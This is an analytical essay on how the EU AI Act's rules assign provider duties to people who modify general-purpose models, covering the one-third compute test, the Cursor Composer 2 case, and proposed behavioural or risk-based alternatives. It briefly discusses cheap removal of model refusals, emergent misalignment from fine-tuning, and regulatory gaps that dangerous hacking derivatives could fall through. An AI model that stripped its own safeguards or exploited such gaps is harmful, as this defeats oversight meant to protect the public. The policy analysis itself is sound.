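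When someone modifies a systemic-risk model enough to count as its provider, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The modifier takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of the estimation method.

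In its notification, the modifier can argue that the specialized model no longer matches the most advanced ones. It cannot base this argument on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission's draft expressly extended these duties beyond the modification and required the modifier to carry out a new risk assessment of the whole model. The final text omits that statement, but it limits only the documentation and copyright duties to the modification.

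A modifier counts as a provider only if it places the model on the EU market, which can include offering it free of charge as part of a commercial activity or building it into its own product. Models released before August 2025 have a grace period until August 2027, but a modifier that becomes a provider probably cannot use it because its model is new.

The original developer may be able to use the grace period even for a new release. The European Commission counts everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model, however much further training the developer does. The Commission says this is because developers constantly make small changes and nobody can yet say clearly which ones matter. The one-third test therefore applies only to outsiders. An outsider could become the provider of a new model by doing the same training that would give the original developer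 only a new version of the old one.

### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose that company A takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.4 × 10^24, or 30%. This is below the one-third threshold, so company A is not a provider. But the modified model's total training compute is now 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk.

Under a rule in the European Commission's draft, if the original was not a systemic-risk model, the Commission would have added the original compute to that of the modification, as long as the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. A total above 10^25 FLOP would have made the modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model. The AI Office pointed out that without this rule, nobody would have assessed the systemic risks of such a model. The final section 3.2 omits the rule. The Commission can still designate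 a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, but the resulting duties fall on a provider, and company A is not one under the one-third test.

Suppose company A adds 30% to the compute used to train an existing model, company B adds 30% to A's total, and company C adds 30% to B's. The last model has used about 2.2 times as much compute as the first (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). If each company compares its addition with the model it received, none of them has exceeded the threshold. If they compare it with the first model, B has added 39% and C 51%, so both are providers. The guidelines do not make clear which model is the "original". They also contain no rule for adding up the compute used by different companies, so if each added 30% of the first model's compute, none would become a provider on either reading.

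A company that modifies a model should not be able to avoid provider status by splitting its training into several runs. The Commission treats an original developer's successive training as one process, and it would be strange to treat a modifier's differently. Section 3.2 does not address this, so the conclusion is an inference from the rest of the guidelines.

### Merged models

Merging the weights of existing models takes almost no computation, so a test that counted only the merging would never make anyone a provider. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission requires the provider of a merged model to count the compute that went into the original weights toward the model's cumulative compute, which decides whether it is presumed to be a systemic-risk model. The Commission does not explain how this rule fits with the one-third test.

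Most merged models combine derivatives of the same base model, so adding up their compute can count the same pre-training more than once. For example, suppose two derivatives of a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP are each fine-tuned with a further 10^20. Their compute adds up to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk, but this counts the pre-training twice. Counting it once gives just over 6 × 10^24. The same choice affects the one-third test. If all the compute used to train the second derivative counts as part of the modification, the modification used about 100% of the original model's compute, and the person who merged the models is a provider. If only the second derivative's fine-tuning counts, the share is about 0.002%. Counting shared training once is more sensible because it happened only once, but the guidelines do not say so.

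### Fine-tuning on someone else's computers

A company that fine-tunes a closed model on the original developer's servers usually never receives the weights. The European Commission says in a footnote that it has to assess who actually modified the model in such cases, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the original developer controls them, the Commission could treat the fine-tuning as the developer's own work. The result would then count as part of the developer's existing model, and the customer would not count as a modifier, however much compute the fine-tuning used.

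With an open-weight model, the modifier normally controls its own copy, but it can still rent computers from a third company that had no part in making the original, as Cursor did for its coding model Composer 2. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that made the base model Kimi K2.5, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training platform hosted by Fireworks AI. Hosting the training probably does not make Fireworks AI the provider, because Cursor directed the training and released the model under its own name. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who "has" a model developed, and the European Commission looks at the contracts, among other things, to decide under whose authority the training took place.

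### Trial runs in reinforcement learning

The annex to the guidelines determines whether a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning count towards the one-third threshold, and it gives two definitions of training compute.

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Compute used to adjust the weights clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether compute used to generate the attempts does, because generating them supplies the material for the adjustment but does not itself change any weights. A narrow reading of the definition would exclude it.

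For a systemic-risk model, the Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate training data that the developer keeps private, even if the developer discards some of the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The Commission does not mention reinforcement learning attempts, but they are very similar to these samples and almost certainly count. Compute used to train a separate model that grades the attempts does not count, and neither does compute used for failed experiments whose results the developer discards. A modifier's total compute can therefore be well above the amount counted for the test.

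The choice of definition can change the compute total considerably. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the modifier trains on every attempt, including the compute used to generate them raises the total by a third. If it trains on only one in ten, it uses about 20 operations per parameter on generation for every six on training, so the total is more than four times as large under the wider definition.

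Someone who modifies an ordinary model may therefore have to count compute twice, using the narrow definition for the one-third test and the wider one to check whether the finished model has passed 10^25 FLOP. The wider definition applies to the second count because the Commission also uses it to assess whether a model poses systemic risk.

### A modification above the line

Cursor, which makes programming software, released Composer 2 in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated sessions of its own software, updating all the model's weights. Cursor reports that the model scored about as well as the leading systems on public programming tests.

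Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 after users found references to Kimi in the product. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training accounted for the rest, which is about three times the original model's compute and about nine times the Commission's threshold.

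Robinson gave a share rather than a figure in FLOP, and Cursor may have included compute that the Commission would leave out. Cursor ran its reinforcement learning on two separate groups of machines, one generating attempts and the other adjusting the weights. Under the narrow definition, only the work of adjusting the weights might count. Even so, Composer 2 would cross the threshold if more than a ninth of Cursor's compute went directly into adjusting weights. That seems very likely, because Cursor also did a large amount of ordinary further training.

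Composer 2 may also have passed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its total training compute was four times that of Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on more than about 13 trillion tokens, that training took over 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put Composer 2 above the threshold. Three much smaller models in the Commission's annex were trained on more tokens than that. Cursor would then be the presumed provider of a systemic-risk model even if Kimi K2.5 was not one, because the annex counts the compute used to train the weights a provider starts from. Cursor's duties would still depend on whether Composer 2 is on the EU market and whether a model specialized in programming counts as general-purpose.

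Cursor went further with Composer 2.5 in May 2026. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, put Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, more than five times the compute used to train the original model. Cursor had started again from the same version of Kimi K2.5, so this was a separate modification of Moonshot's model rather than a further step in a chain of modifications. Cursor has since said it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute in total. The one-third test will not apply to that model because there is no original to compare it with.

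## Does the one-third test pick out the dangerous modifications?

The one-third test mostly does not pick out the dangerous modifications, because the share of compute that a modifier adds is a poor guide to danger, even if it is a fair guide to how much the model has changed. Someone can remove a model's refusals for about $1,200 and stay far below the threshold, while a company that teaches a model a new language can exceed it. The Commission's wording may let it act against a cheap but dangerous modification, although its public statements suggest that it rarely would. Researchers and lawyers have proposed alternatives based on a model's behaviour or on likely risks, but these would require a modifier to do more work to find out whether it had any duties.

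### The Commission's reasoning

The European Commission starts from a formula in which training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. That holds for ordinary fine-tuning, but not for every way of altering a model. Merging two models, or quantising one (storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on smaller computers), uses almost no training compute, however much the model's behaviour changes.

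The Commission is right that a relative threshold treats models equally whatever their number of parameters, but the threshold also depends on how much data the original developer used. Suppose one model with eight billion parameters was trained on 3 trillion tokens and another of the same size on 15 trillion. A modifier would become a provider after adding more than 1 trillion tokens to the first model's training or more than 5 trillion to the second's.

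Scaling the threshold with the original model's training compute makes some sense as a measure of change, since new data probably alters a model less when it has already learned from much more. But it is a worse measure of danger, because a model with more training is likely to be more capable, yet its modifiers can add more compute before they have any duties. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a modifier could add 3.3 × 10^25 without exceeding the threshold. That is more than three times the compute at which the AI Act presumes a whole model poses systemic risk.

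The Commission also expects that a modification using this much compute will change the model significantly. More data of the same kind usually does change a model more, but the danger depends on the data's subject and on whether the modifier is adding or removing something. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. They wrote their study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Getting a model to stop refusing requests is a removal, which helps explain why it takes so little compute. The Commission nevertheless uses the same threshold for additions and removals.

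Even minimal fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, as in "emergent misalignment". *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker (a law professor) and Holweg (a professor of operations management at Oxford), cites research on this effect and concludes that neither the size of the dataset nor the number of altered parameters can reliably separate minor changes from serious ones.

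For systemic-risk models, the Commission adds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of a very large modification. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones, so nobody else needs to assess them. That is plausible when a modification removes refusals, which a developer can test for itself, but much less plausible when it adds skills. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon.

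The Commission's remaining reason is that many people modify models, and it wants conditions they can check easily. The one-third test is easy to check because a modifier can usually do the calculation before training begins, without testing anything. This is a reason to spare people paperwork, but it does not make the exempt modifications any safer.

### A harmless provider and a dangerous non-provider

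Suppose a company trains the 3-trillion-token model on another 1.2 trillion tokens of Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian text. This adds 40% to the original compute, so the company becomes a provider if it places the result on the EU market. The new languages make the model more useful but hardly more dangerous. The training might accidentally weaken some refusals, but much smaller modifications that fall below the threshold might do that too.

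The company's duties are still fairly sensible in this case, because businesses that build on the model need to know how well it handles the new languages, and the 1.2 trillion tokens of training text may well include copyrighted work. The duties are harder to defend if the original was a systemic-risk model, because the company would then have to evaluate and reduce systemic risks that its language training had little to do with.

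Hacker and Holweg give the example of someone who fine-tunes another developer's systemic-risk model on a small collection of hate speech. If only original developers had duties, the person who did the fine-tuning would not have to assess or reduce the risk. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems would not help either, since producing hate speech does not by itself make a chatbot a high-risk system. The one-third test also leaves the person without these duties whenever the fine-tuning is small.

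The test therefore suits the documentation and copyright duties better than the duty to check a model for dangerous skills. A large modification usually involves a lot of new data, which is a good reason to require documentation and a copyright policy. But the amount of data is a poor guide to whether the model needs that check.

### Could the Commission act below one third?

The underlying rule, in paragraph 62 of the guidelines, requires a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is only "indicative" of such a change. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, treat paragraph 62 as the overarching rule and conclude that other modifications could also qualify. They report that the AI Office acknowledged the threshold's limits after people raised them in the consultation.

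The European Commission's General FAQ, by contrast, presents exceeding the one-third threshold as the condition for modifiers to come under the rules. The Stack also reported that only modifiers who exceed it are covered. But the FAQ also says the Commission will always need to assess individual cases, so it has not completely ruled out acting below the threshold.

A footnote in the guidelines makes such action harder, because it lists only two events that currently oblige a provider to notify the European Commission of a systemic-risk model: reaching 10^25 FLOP, and modifying a systemic-risk model by more than the threshold for modifiers. Someone who made a small but dangerous modification would not have to notify the Commission, even if it later decided that they were a provider.

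Law firms do not settle the question. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case assessment, with a general presumption of significant change above one third. In CMS's two examples, a modifier does not become a provider through modest fine-tuning that stays well below the threshold and changes nothing important, but does through substantial training that exceeds the threshold and materially changes the model. Neither example covers a modification that stays well below the threshold but makes a model much more dangerous.

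The Commission can probably act below the one-third threshold, but it seems to have given modifiers good reason to think it won't. A company facing a fine could cite the FAQ in its defence.

Even if the Commission acted, the Act's definition of systemic risk would limit what it could require. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", and a modifier could make an ordinary model much better at one kind of attack without bringing it to the level of the most advanced models. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider if it found a significant change in capabilities, but the modifier would then owe only the documentation and copyright duties.

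To require more, the Commission would also have to designate the derivative as a systemic-risk model. It can do this, with or without an alert from its scientific panel, if it finds that the derivative rivals the most advanced models in capability or impact. The additional duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and by then an open-weight derivative could have been online for months.

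When the original is already a systemic-risk model, however, anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version takes on the full duties at once. Whether removing refusals changes the model's systemic risk is debatable, and the guidelines do not address it. The better answer is that it does, because the Act also requires providers to reduce systemic risk, and someone who undoes that work increases the risk that remains. A modifier could argue that the systemic risk is unchanged, since the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

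### Comparing the models' behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the original and modified models and measuring how differently they behave. They say there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one, and they leave the threshold to policymakers. They were part of a group of 15 outside experts who advised the Commission between September 2024 and June 2025, but their study does not represent the Commission's official position.

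In the method they prefer, evaluators give each model a capability level in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a₁ to a₄ are the original model's levels and b₁ to b₄ the modified model's. Suppose the original has levels 4, 3, 3 and 2. If one modifier raises every level by half a point, the distance is 2. If another raises only the last level, by 1.5 points, the distance is 1.5, so the broad improvement counts as the larger change.

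Evaluators could instead use only the largest single difference. That would reverse the order, giving the broad improvement 0.5 and the narrow one 1.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes every change. When several modifications push a model in the same direction, their sums also add up to the sum for the total change, which would help with a chain of modifiers who each stay below a threshold. The largest difference seems more useful for finding specialists.

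Neither version is likely to be good at picking out dangerous modifications, because a new skill in virology or hacking would barely show up in four broad domains. Pacchiardi and colleagues say their preferred method is unsuitable for detecting a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. They accept this because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of things they can do. But a dangerous specialist may have improved at only a few tasks.

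The other method compares the two models' answers question by question. It uses a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The score is 1 when the models always choose the same answer with complete confidence, and 0 when they agree no more often than two independent models with the same accuracy would. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every answer, while a simpler version uses only the answers they choose.

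To illustrate the simpler version, suppose both models take two 100-question tests, one on general knowledge and one on hacking. Each question has four possible answers.

| Test | Original correct | Modified correct | Same answer chosen | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 70 | 70 | 97 | 52% | 0.94 |
| Hacking | 40 | 80 | 50 | 36% | 0.22 |

For the hacking test, two independent models would both be right on 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, of the questions. They would both be wrong on 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, and would choose the same one of the three wrong answers on a third of those, which adds 4%. The expected agreement is therefore 36%, and CAPA is (0.50 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 0.22.

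The two models look almost identical on general knowledge but very different on hacking. A regulator would therefore have to choose the right questions in advance. If it did, this method could detect a specialist that the comparison of broad capabilities would miss.

A low score still doesn't prove that a model has become more dangerous. If the original had answered 80 hacking questions correctly and the modified version only 40, CAPA would again be 0.22, even though the model had become worse at hacking. The sum of capability differences has the same limitation, because it doesn't show whether each level went up or down. Someone would still have to check the direction of the change and decide whether it mattered.

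A model with its refusals removed could look much like the original under the scoring method that Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend. They suggest counting only the probability that a model gives to the listed answers and ignoring everything else it might write, which makes scores easier to compare but would probably also hide a tendency to refuse. They recognise that a model's risk can change when its behavioural tendencies do, even if its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring this to future work. They also leave open when a modification causes a model to gain or lose systemic risk, though they mention training that makes a model expert in chemical or biological hazards as an example of how it might.

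Because testing every derivative would be slow, the study also considers indirect measures, or proxies, such as the cost of the modification, its compute, or the amount and variety of data. Researchers would apply one modification method to several models in systematically varied amounts and measure how much each model's capabilities changed. If a proxy predicted the change well, a regulator could set a threshold for it. Researchers would have to repeat this for each common method, because some methods achieve the same change with much less compute than others.

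The one-third test is a proxy of this kind. Even if experiments supported it, it would predict only how much a model's general capabilities had changed, not how dangerous the model had become.

### Adding a review of the consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a second way to become a provider. They were writing about the Commission's April 2025 draft, but their argument still applies because they understood the draft's threshold as a third of the original model's compute, as in the final guidelines.

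They considered treating every fine-tuned model as significantly changed until tests showed otherwise. This would fit the Act's focus on risk, but many smaller companies lack the skills or money for the tests. Using compute alone would be much simpler, but would miss dangerous changes that take little compute. Under their compromise, "compute and consequence scanning", a modifier becomes a provider if the modification exceeds the compute threshold or a structured review finds that it creates major risks.

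The review draws on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method for ranking possible failures by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. Under this test, someone who changes a model's weights to remove its refusals would typically become a provider, however much compute they use. Training a model on well-curated industrial data generally would not make someone a provider, but training it on hate speech would. Even connecting an unchanged model to a collection of sensitive nuclear documents could make someone a provider.

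Hacker and Holweg would also match the duties to the risk. A modifier who significantly changed any risk covered by the Act would owe the ordinary duties of a provider, but would owe the additional safety duties only if the change related to systemic risk. This fits the risk better than the one-third test, under which the amount of training can determine whether a modifier owes either set of duties.

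However, their test would cover many modifications that have nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports and the model then falsely accuses a real person of a crime. They would treat the company as a provider even if it had used very little compute. Their test would also generally cover reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, a common way to make a model more helpful, unless testing showed that the model's risks had stayed stable.

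The review also depends on judgement, usually that of a company with an interest in finding no major risk. It should work reasonably well when the training data is obviously hazardous. It is less likely to reveal emergent misalignment, one of Hacker and Holweg's main reasons for distrusting compute, because the effects are unexpected and finding them requires testing the finished model.

The legal basis is uncertain too. Hacker and Holweg rely on an analogy with Article 25 of the Act, which makes someone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system its provider. That rule doesn't cover modifications of general-purpose models, and they accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the analogy holds.

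### Lessons from product safety

The think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) has criticized the Act's use of compute more generally. Its *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that compute thresholds may soon become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialized models improve.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) deals mainly with high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and medicine, and only briefly with modified general-purpose models. It recommends that the AI Office begin with qualitative criteria, such as whether a new function creates or increases a risk. Numerical thresholds could support these criteria where feasible. The AI Office could also publish examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software already does.

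The report points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The draft's factors for assessing a software update include whether it makes new attacks possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. A similar test for AI models would identify a model specialized for hacking, regardless of how much compute its training used.

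The provider of a high-risk system has to assess it for a stated purpose, so a later change can be judged against that assessment. General-purpose AI usually has no such baseline. The developer of a systemic-risk model does have to assess its risks, and that assessment could serve as a baseline if modifiers could see the results. For smaller models, the modifier might have to assess the original as well as the modified version.

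CERRE also warns that too broad a definition would discourage companies from improving their products. It suggests leaving routine updates alone but checking periodically whether a series of small ones has added up to a substantial change. Applied to models, such checks could help catch successive modifications that each stay below one third. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the series in which the report appeared, though CERRE says the views are the author's own.

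### Testing before knowing whether duties apply

All these alternatives lose the main advantage of the one-third test, which is that modifiers can usually work out in advance whether they will count as providers. If the result depends on behaviour, a company has to pay to train the model and then test it before it knows whether it is a provider. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this kind of assessment "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find reliable proxies.

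| Test | When the modifier knows the result | Cheap removal of refusals | Costly training in a new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third test | Usually before training | Not a provider | Provider |
| Comparing broad capabilities | After testing both models | Probably not a provider | Depends on the threshold |
| Comparing answers | After testing both models | Depends on the questions and scoring | Depends on the questions |
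| Compute and consequence scanning | Often before training; sometimes after tests | Typically a provider | Provider |

Testing may take little compute. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on testing fine-tuned models, reports that a full audit of training procedures like those it studied takes minutes to hours of compute. But an auditor needs the training data and the exact procedure to repeat the training, and a company may not want to share them. The paper also warns that results for one version of a model do not describe the next, so a company that regularly retrains its model would have to keep testing it.

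Tests for dangerous skills need expert questions as well as computing time, and small companies are unlikely to have suitable questions of their own. The AI Office could help by providing shared tests, though it would have to keep the most hazardous questions confidential.

Uncertainty about the rules already creates extra work. Endal and colleagues suggest that cautious companies document every modification, even if the law may not require it. One company in their article, which sells a chatbot platform based on an OpenAI model, documented its changes after concluding that it was not a provider. It had only changed prompts and connected the model to customers' documents. Businesses like this are the most likely to take such precautions, while someone who removes a model's refusals and sells it for hacking has little reason to.

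A simpler first step would be to ask what the new training data is about. Modifiers normally know this before they start, so most could rule out hazardous fields without running any tests. Only those training a model on subjects such as cyberattacks or dangerous biology would need to test the result, however little compute they used. This approach would miss the accidental effects of harmless data and most modifications that remove refusals, so removing safeguards would need its own rule.

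## Can a derivative fall outside the EU rules on general-purpose models altogether?

A derivative can fall outside the EU rules on general-purpose models if it does too few things well to count as general-purpose, or if its maker never supplies it commercially on the EU market. Most language models fine-tuned for cyberattack can still converse and write code, so they remain general-purpose. A hobbyist who posts one for free is more likely to be outside the rules than a company that sells one. If a dangerous model is too narrow to be general-purpose, the Commission cannot designate it as a systemic-risk model, and the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems seldom cover tools built for attack.

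### The definition and its exception

Article 3(63) of the AI Act makes generality the main condition for counting as a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes such a model as one that has "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

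The definition of a general-purpose model does not mention compute, so the threshold of 10^23 FLOP in the European Commission's guidelines is not decisive. The Commission counts a model below the threshold if it has significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks competently. In exceptional cases, it excludes a model above the threshold that lacks one of these qualities.

The Commission illustrates this with several models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. One of them transcribes speech. It generates text, so it meets the criterion, but the Commission does not count it as general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. Models that play chess or simulate the weather fail the criterion because they generate neither language nor images or video from text, and their narrow range of tasks confirms that they are not general-purpose.

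The transcription model is the closest comparison for a specialized language model, because it meets the numerical threshold but still falls outside the rules. However, its developer trained it only for transcription from the start. The Commission gives no example of a general model that someone later specialized, which is how most dangerous specialist models would arise.

A model fine-tuned from one above the threshold is usually above it too. The European Commission's online answers say that the 10^23 FLOP threshold applies to cumulative compute, including the compute used to train any weights the modifier started from. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to an estimate based on its chip hours, so any model fine-tuned from it has at least 37 times the threshold compute. Only the exception for narrow models could take such a derivative out of the general-purpose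 category.

### Applying the exception to three derivatives

If someone fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b for cyberattack and the result can still hold a conversation, answer science questions and write ordinary software, it is still a general-purpose model. The Commission treats code as a kind of text, and it gives language a central place in its criterion because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Cursor's Composer 2 is probably general-purpose too, because programming involves many different tasks and a model built on Kimi K2.5 is unlikely to have lost all its other abilities. Whether the modifier has any duties would still usually depend on the one-third test.

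A modifier might train the model on hacking for so long that its other skills decay. If its score on a general knowledge test falls from 80% to 60% but it can still summarize and translate, it remains general-purpose. If it does no better than guessing on the test and can no longer hold a conversation, it probably stops being general-purpose. The Commission has not said how many tasks count as a "wide range" or how well a model must do them, though it may use benchmarks in future.

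The modifier alone would judge, at least at first, whether its model is too narrow to count as general-purpose. A provider that contests systemic-risk status has to send the Commission its arguments and carries the burden of proof, but the guidelines contain no such procedure for the generality exception. A modifier can therefore rely on the exception without telling anyone.

A modifier should not be able to take a model out of the general-purpose category by building a product that passes it only hacking questions, because the rules apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use. Training the model to refuse all other requests should not work either, because the definition depends on what a model can do and refusals are often easy to remove. The Commission has not addressed that case, however.

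A large loss of skills can also make the modifier a provider, because the Commission treats a significant change in a model's generality as a reason to do so. But if the model loses so many skills that it is no longer general-purpose, the provider duties disappear. Read literally, the rules could exempt a company whose training destroyed nearly all of a model's range of tasks while imposing duties on one whose heavy training halved it.

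Few people who want a hacking tool would destroy those skills, because hacking depends on many of them. Some biological tools can be much narrower. Like the Commission's weather model, a model that produces only protein sequences generates no ordinary language, so it would probably fall outside the rules however dangerous its designs were.

The third derivative is a small student model that scans software for one kind of flaw. If it has 300 million parameters and its maker trains it from scratch on 50 billion tokens, training takes 6 × 300 million × 50 billion, or 9 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about a thousandth of the threshold, and the model does only one task, so it is not general-purpose. A student with 3 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens would also be below the threshold, at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, but it could still be general-purpose if it conversed, translated and wrote code competently.

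| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Range of tasks | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcription (Commission's example) | 10^24 | Narrow | No |
| Chess or weather (Commission's examples) | 10^24 | Narrow | No |
| Cyberattack derivative that still converses and codes | About 3.7 × 10^24 | Wide | Yes |
| Cyberattack derivative whose other skills have decayed | About 3.7 × 10^24 | Depends on the remaining skills | Unclear; no if very few remain |
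| Small student that finds one kind of flaw | 9 × 10^19 | Narrow | No |

### The Commission's earlier answer

Before it published the guidelines, the European Commission seemed to take a broader view of which specialized models count as general-purpose. Its Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, said that a model could be general even if someone had fine-tuned it to be "particularly good at a specific task" or at several tasks in one domain.

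This is compatible with the later exception if the deciding factor is what the model can still do, rather than what its maker wanted it for. A model that excels at hacking can still be adequate at many other tasks, whereas the transcription model can only transcribe.

A model that does many things within one field but little outside it is harder to classify. The earlier answer suggests it may be general-purpose, but in the guidelines the Commission treats playing video games and modelling physical systems as narrow sets of tasks, even though each covers many activities.

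The result therefore depends on how finely the Commission divides up tasks. A hacking specialist is narrow if breaking into a network is one task, but it has a fairly wide range if reading documentation, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and planning the next step are separate tasks. The second approach seems better for language models, because each of those skills is also useful for ordinary work. Recital 98 supports it too. Under that recital, models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data.

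### Derivatives that nobody places on the EU market

Even with a general-purpose derivative, no one has a provider's duties until someone places the model on the EU market. The Act defines this as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Posting a model for public download can qualify. The provider is then the person who developed and uploaded the model, not the site that hosts it.

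A model is placed on the market only when it is first supplied in the EU, so someone who reposts a model already available there is probably not placing it on the market. This would cover most people who publish compressed copies of models whose refusals have been removed, since compression takes almost no training compute and is unlikely to make them providers of a new model.

The commercial-activity requirement matters most for hobbyists. The Commission says only that an open-source release "can" be a placing on the market, and the Act does not define "commercial activity". The Blue Guide, which the Commission cites on this point, treats occasional supply by hobbyists as normally outside a business context. Someone who posts one uncensored model under a pseudonym and earns nothing from it is therefore probably outside the rules. A company like Venice.ai, which commissioned such a model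 for its own paid service, has a much weaker case for being outside them.

A developer can also exclude the EU from its distribution. If it first supplies the model to a company outside the EU and clearly rules out use in the EU, but that company sells a product containing the model there anyway, the company becomes the model's provider. The Commission does not say whether a notice on a public download page would be enough if Europeans could still download the files.

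Someone who fine-tunes a model and keeps it on their own computer for private use does not supply it to anyone. A business that keeps a model internal can still fall under the rules, because the Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. In its earlier answers, the Commission also said that the exemption for purely internal use did not apply if the model posed systemic risk.

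This produces a strange result when a criminal group uses its own derivative to steal patients' records from a European hospital. If the group's crimes count as a commercial activity, it might count as having placed the model on the market, because the theft affects people's rights. It would be a provider only if it had also changed the model enough, and even then it would be unlikely to send the Commission its documentation.

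The AI Act excludes models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that lawmakers kept this exclusion. A modifier could label a hacking model "research only" and post it publicly, but the label would be weak evidence of a solely scientific purpose if anyone could download the model and use it for something else.

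### Lighter duties for open-source releases

Releasing a derivative as open source does not stop it from being a general-purpose model under the EU rules. But unless the model poses systemic risk, the open-source exemption removes the provider's duty to prepare technical documentation, including the model's test results. The provider of a dangerous derivative then owes the authorities little information about what it can do.

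The European Commission grants the open-source exemption only if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model without payment. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Limiting the model to research or non-commercial use disqualifies it, as does requiring a separate licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. A modifier who labels a model "research only" could therefore lose the open-source exemption without qualifying for the research exemption.

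The provider can keep the exemption while selling optional support or a premium version with extra features, as long as the open version remains free and usable without them. It loses the exemption if it hosts the model only on its own site and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there.

A developer can restrict a model for safety and keep the exemption if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups of users. For example, the developer can check users' identities before a download or forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, which could include cyberattacks. But the Commission does not require such restrictions, so a modifier can publish a hacking model without any and still qualify.

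### The power to designate a model

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, as long as its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The Commission also considers tests of the model's capabilities, its autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users.

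A small model specialised in hacking would do badly on most of the criteria for size and reach. It would be most likely to meet the standard through its test results, autonomy and use of tools. The Commission accepted in its earlier answers that a model below the state of the art could pose systemic risk because of its reach or the software built around it, so a smaller model could be designated.

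However, the Act allows the Commission to designate only general-purpose models. If a derivative can only find and exploit flaws in industrial control systems, the Commission cannot designate it, even if it does that better than any frontier model. The Commission also cannot use its powers under the general-purpose rules to demand information, evaluate the derivative or order its recall.

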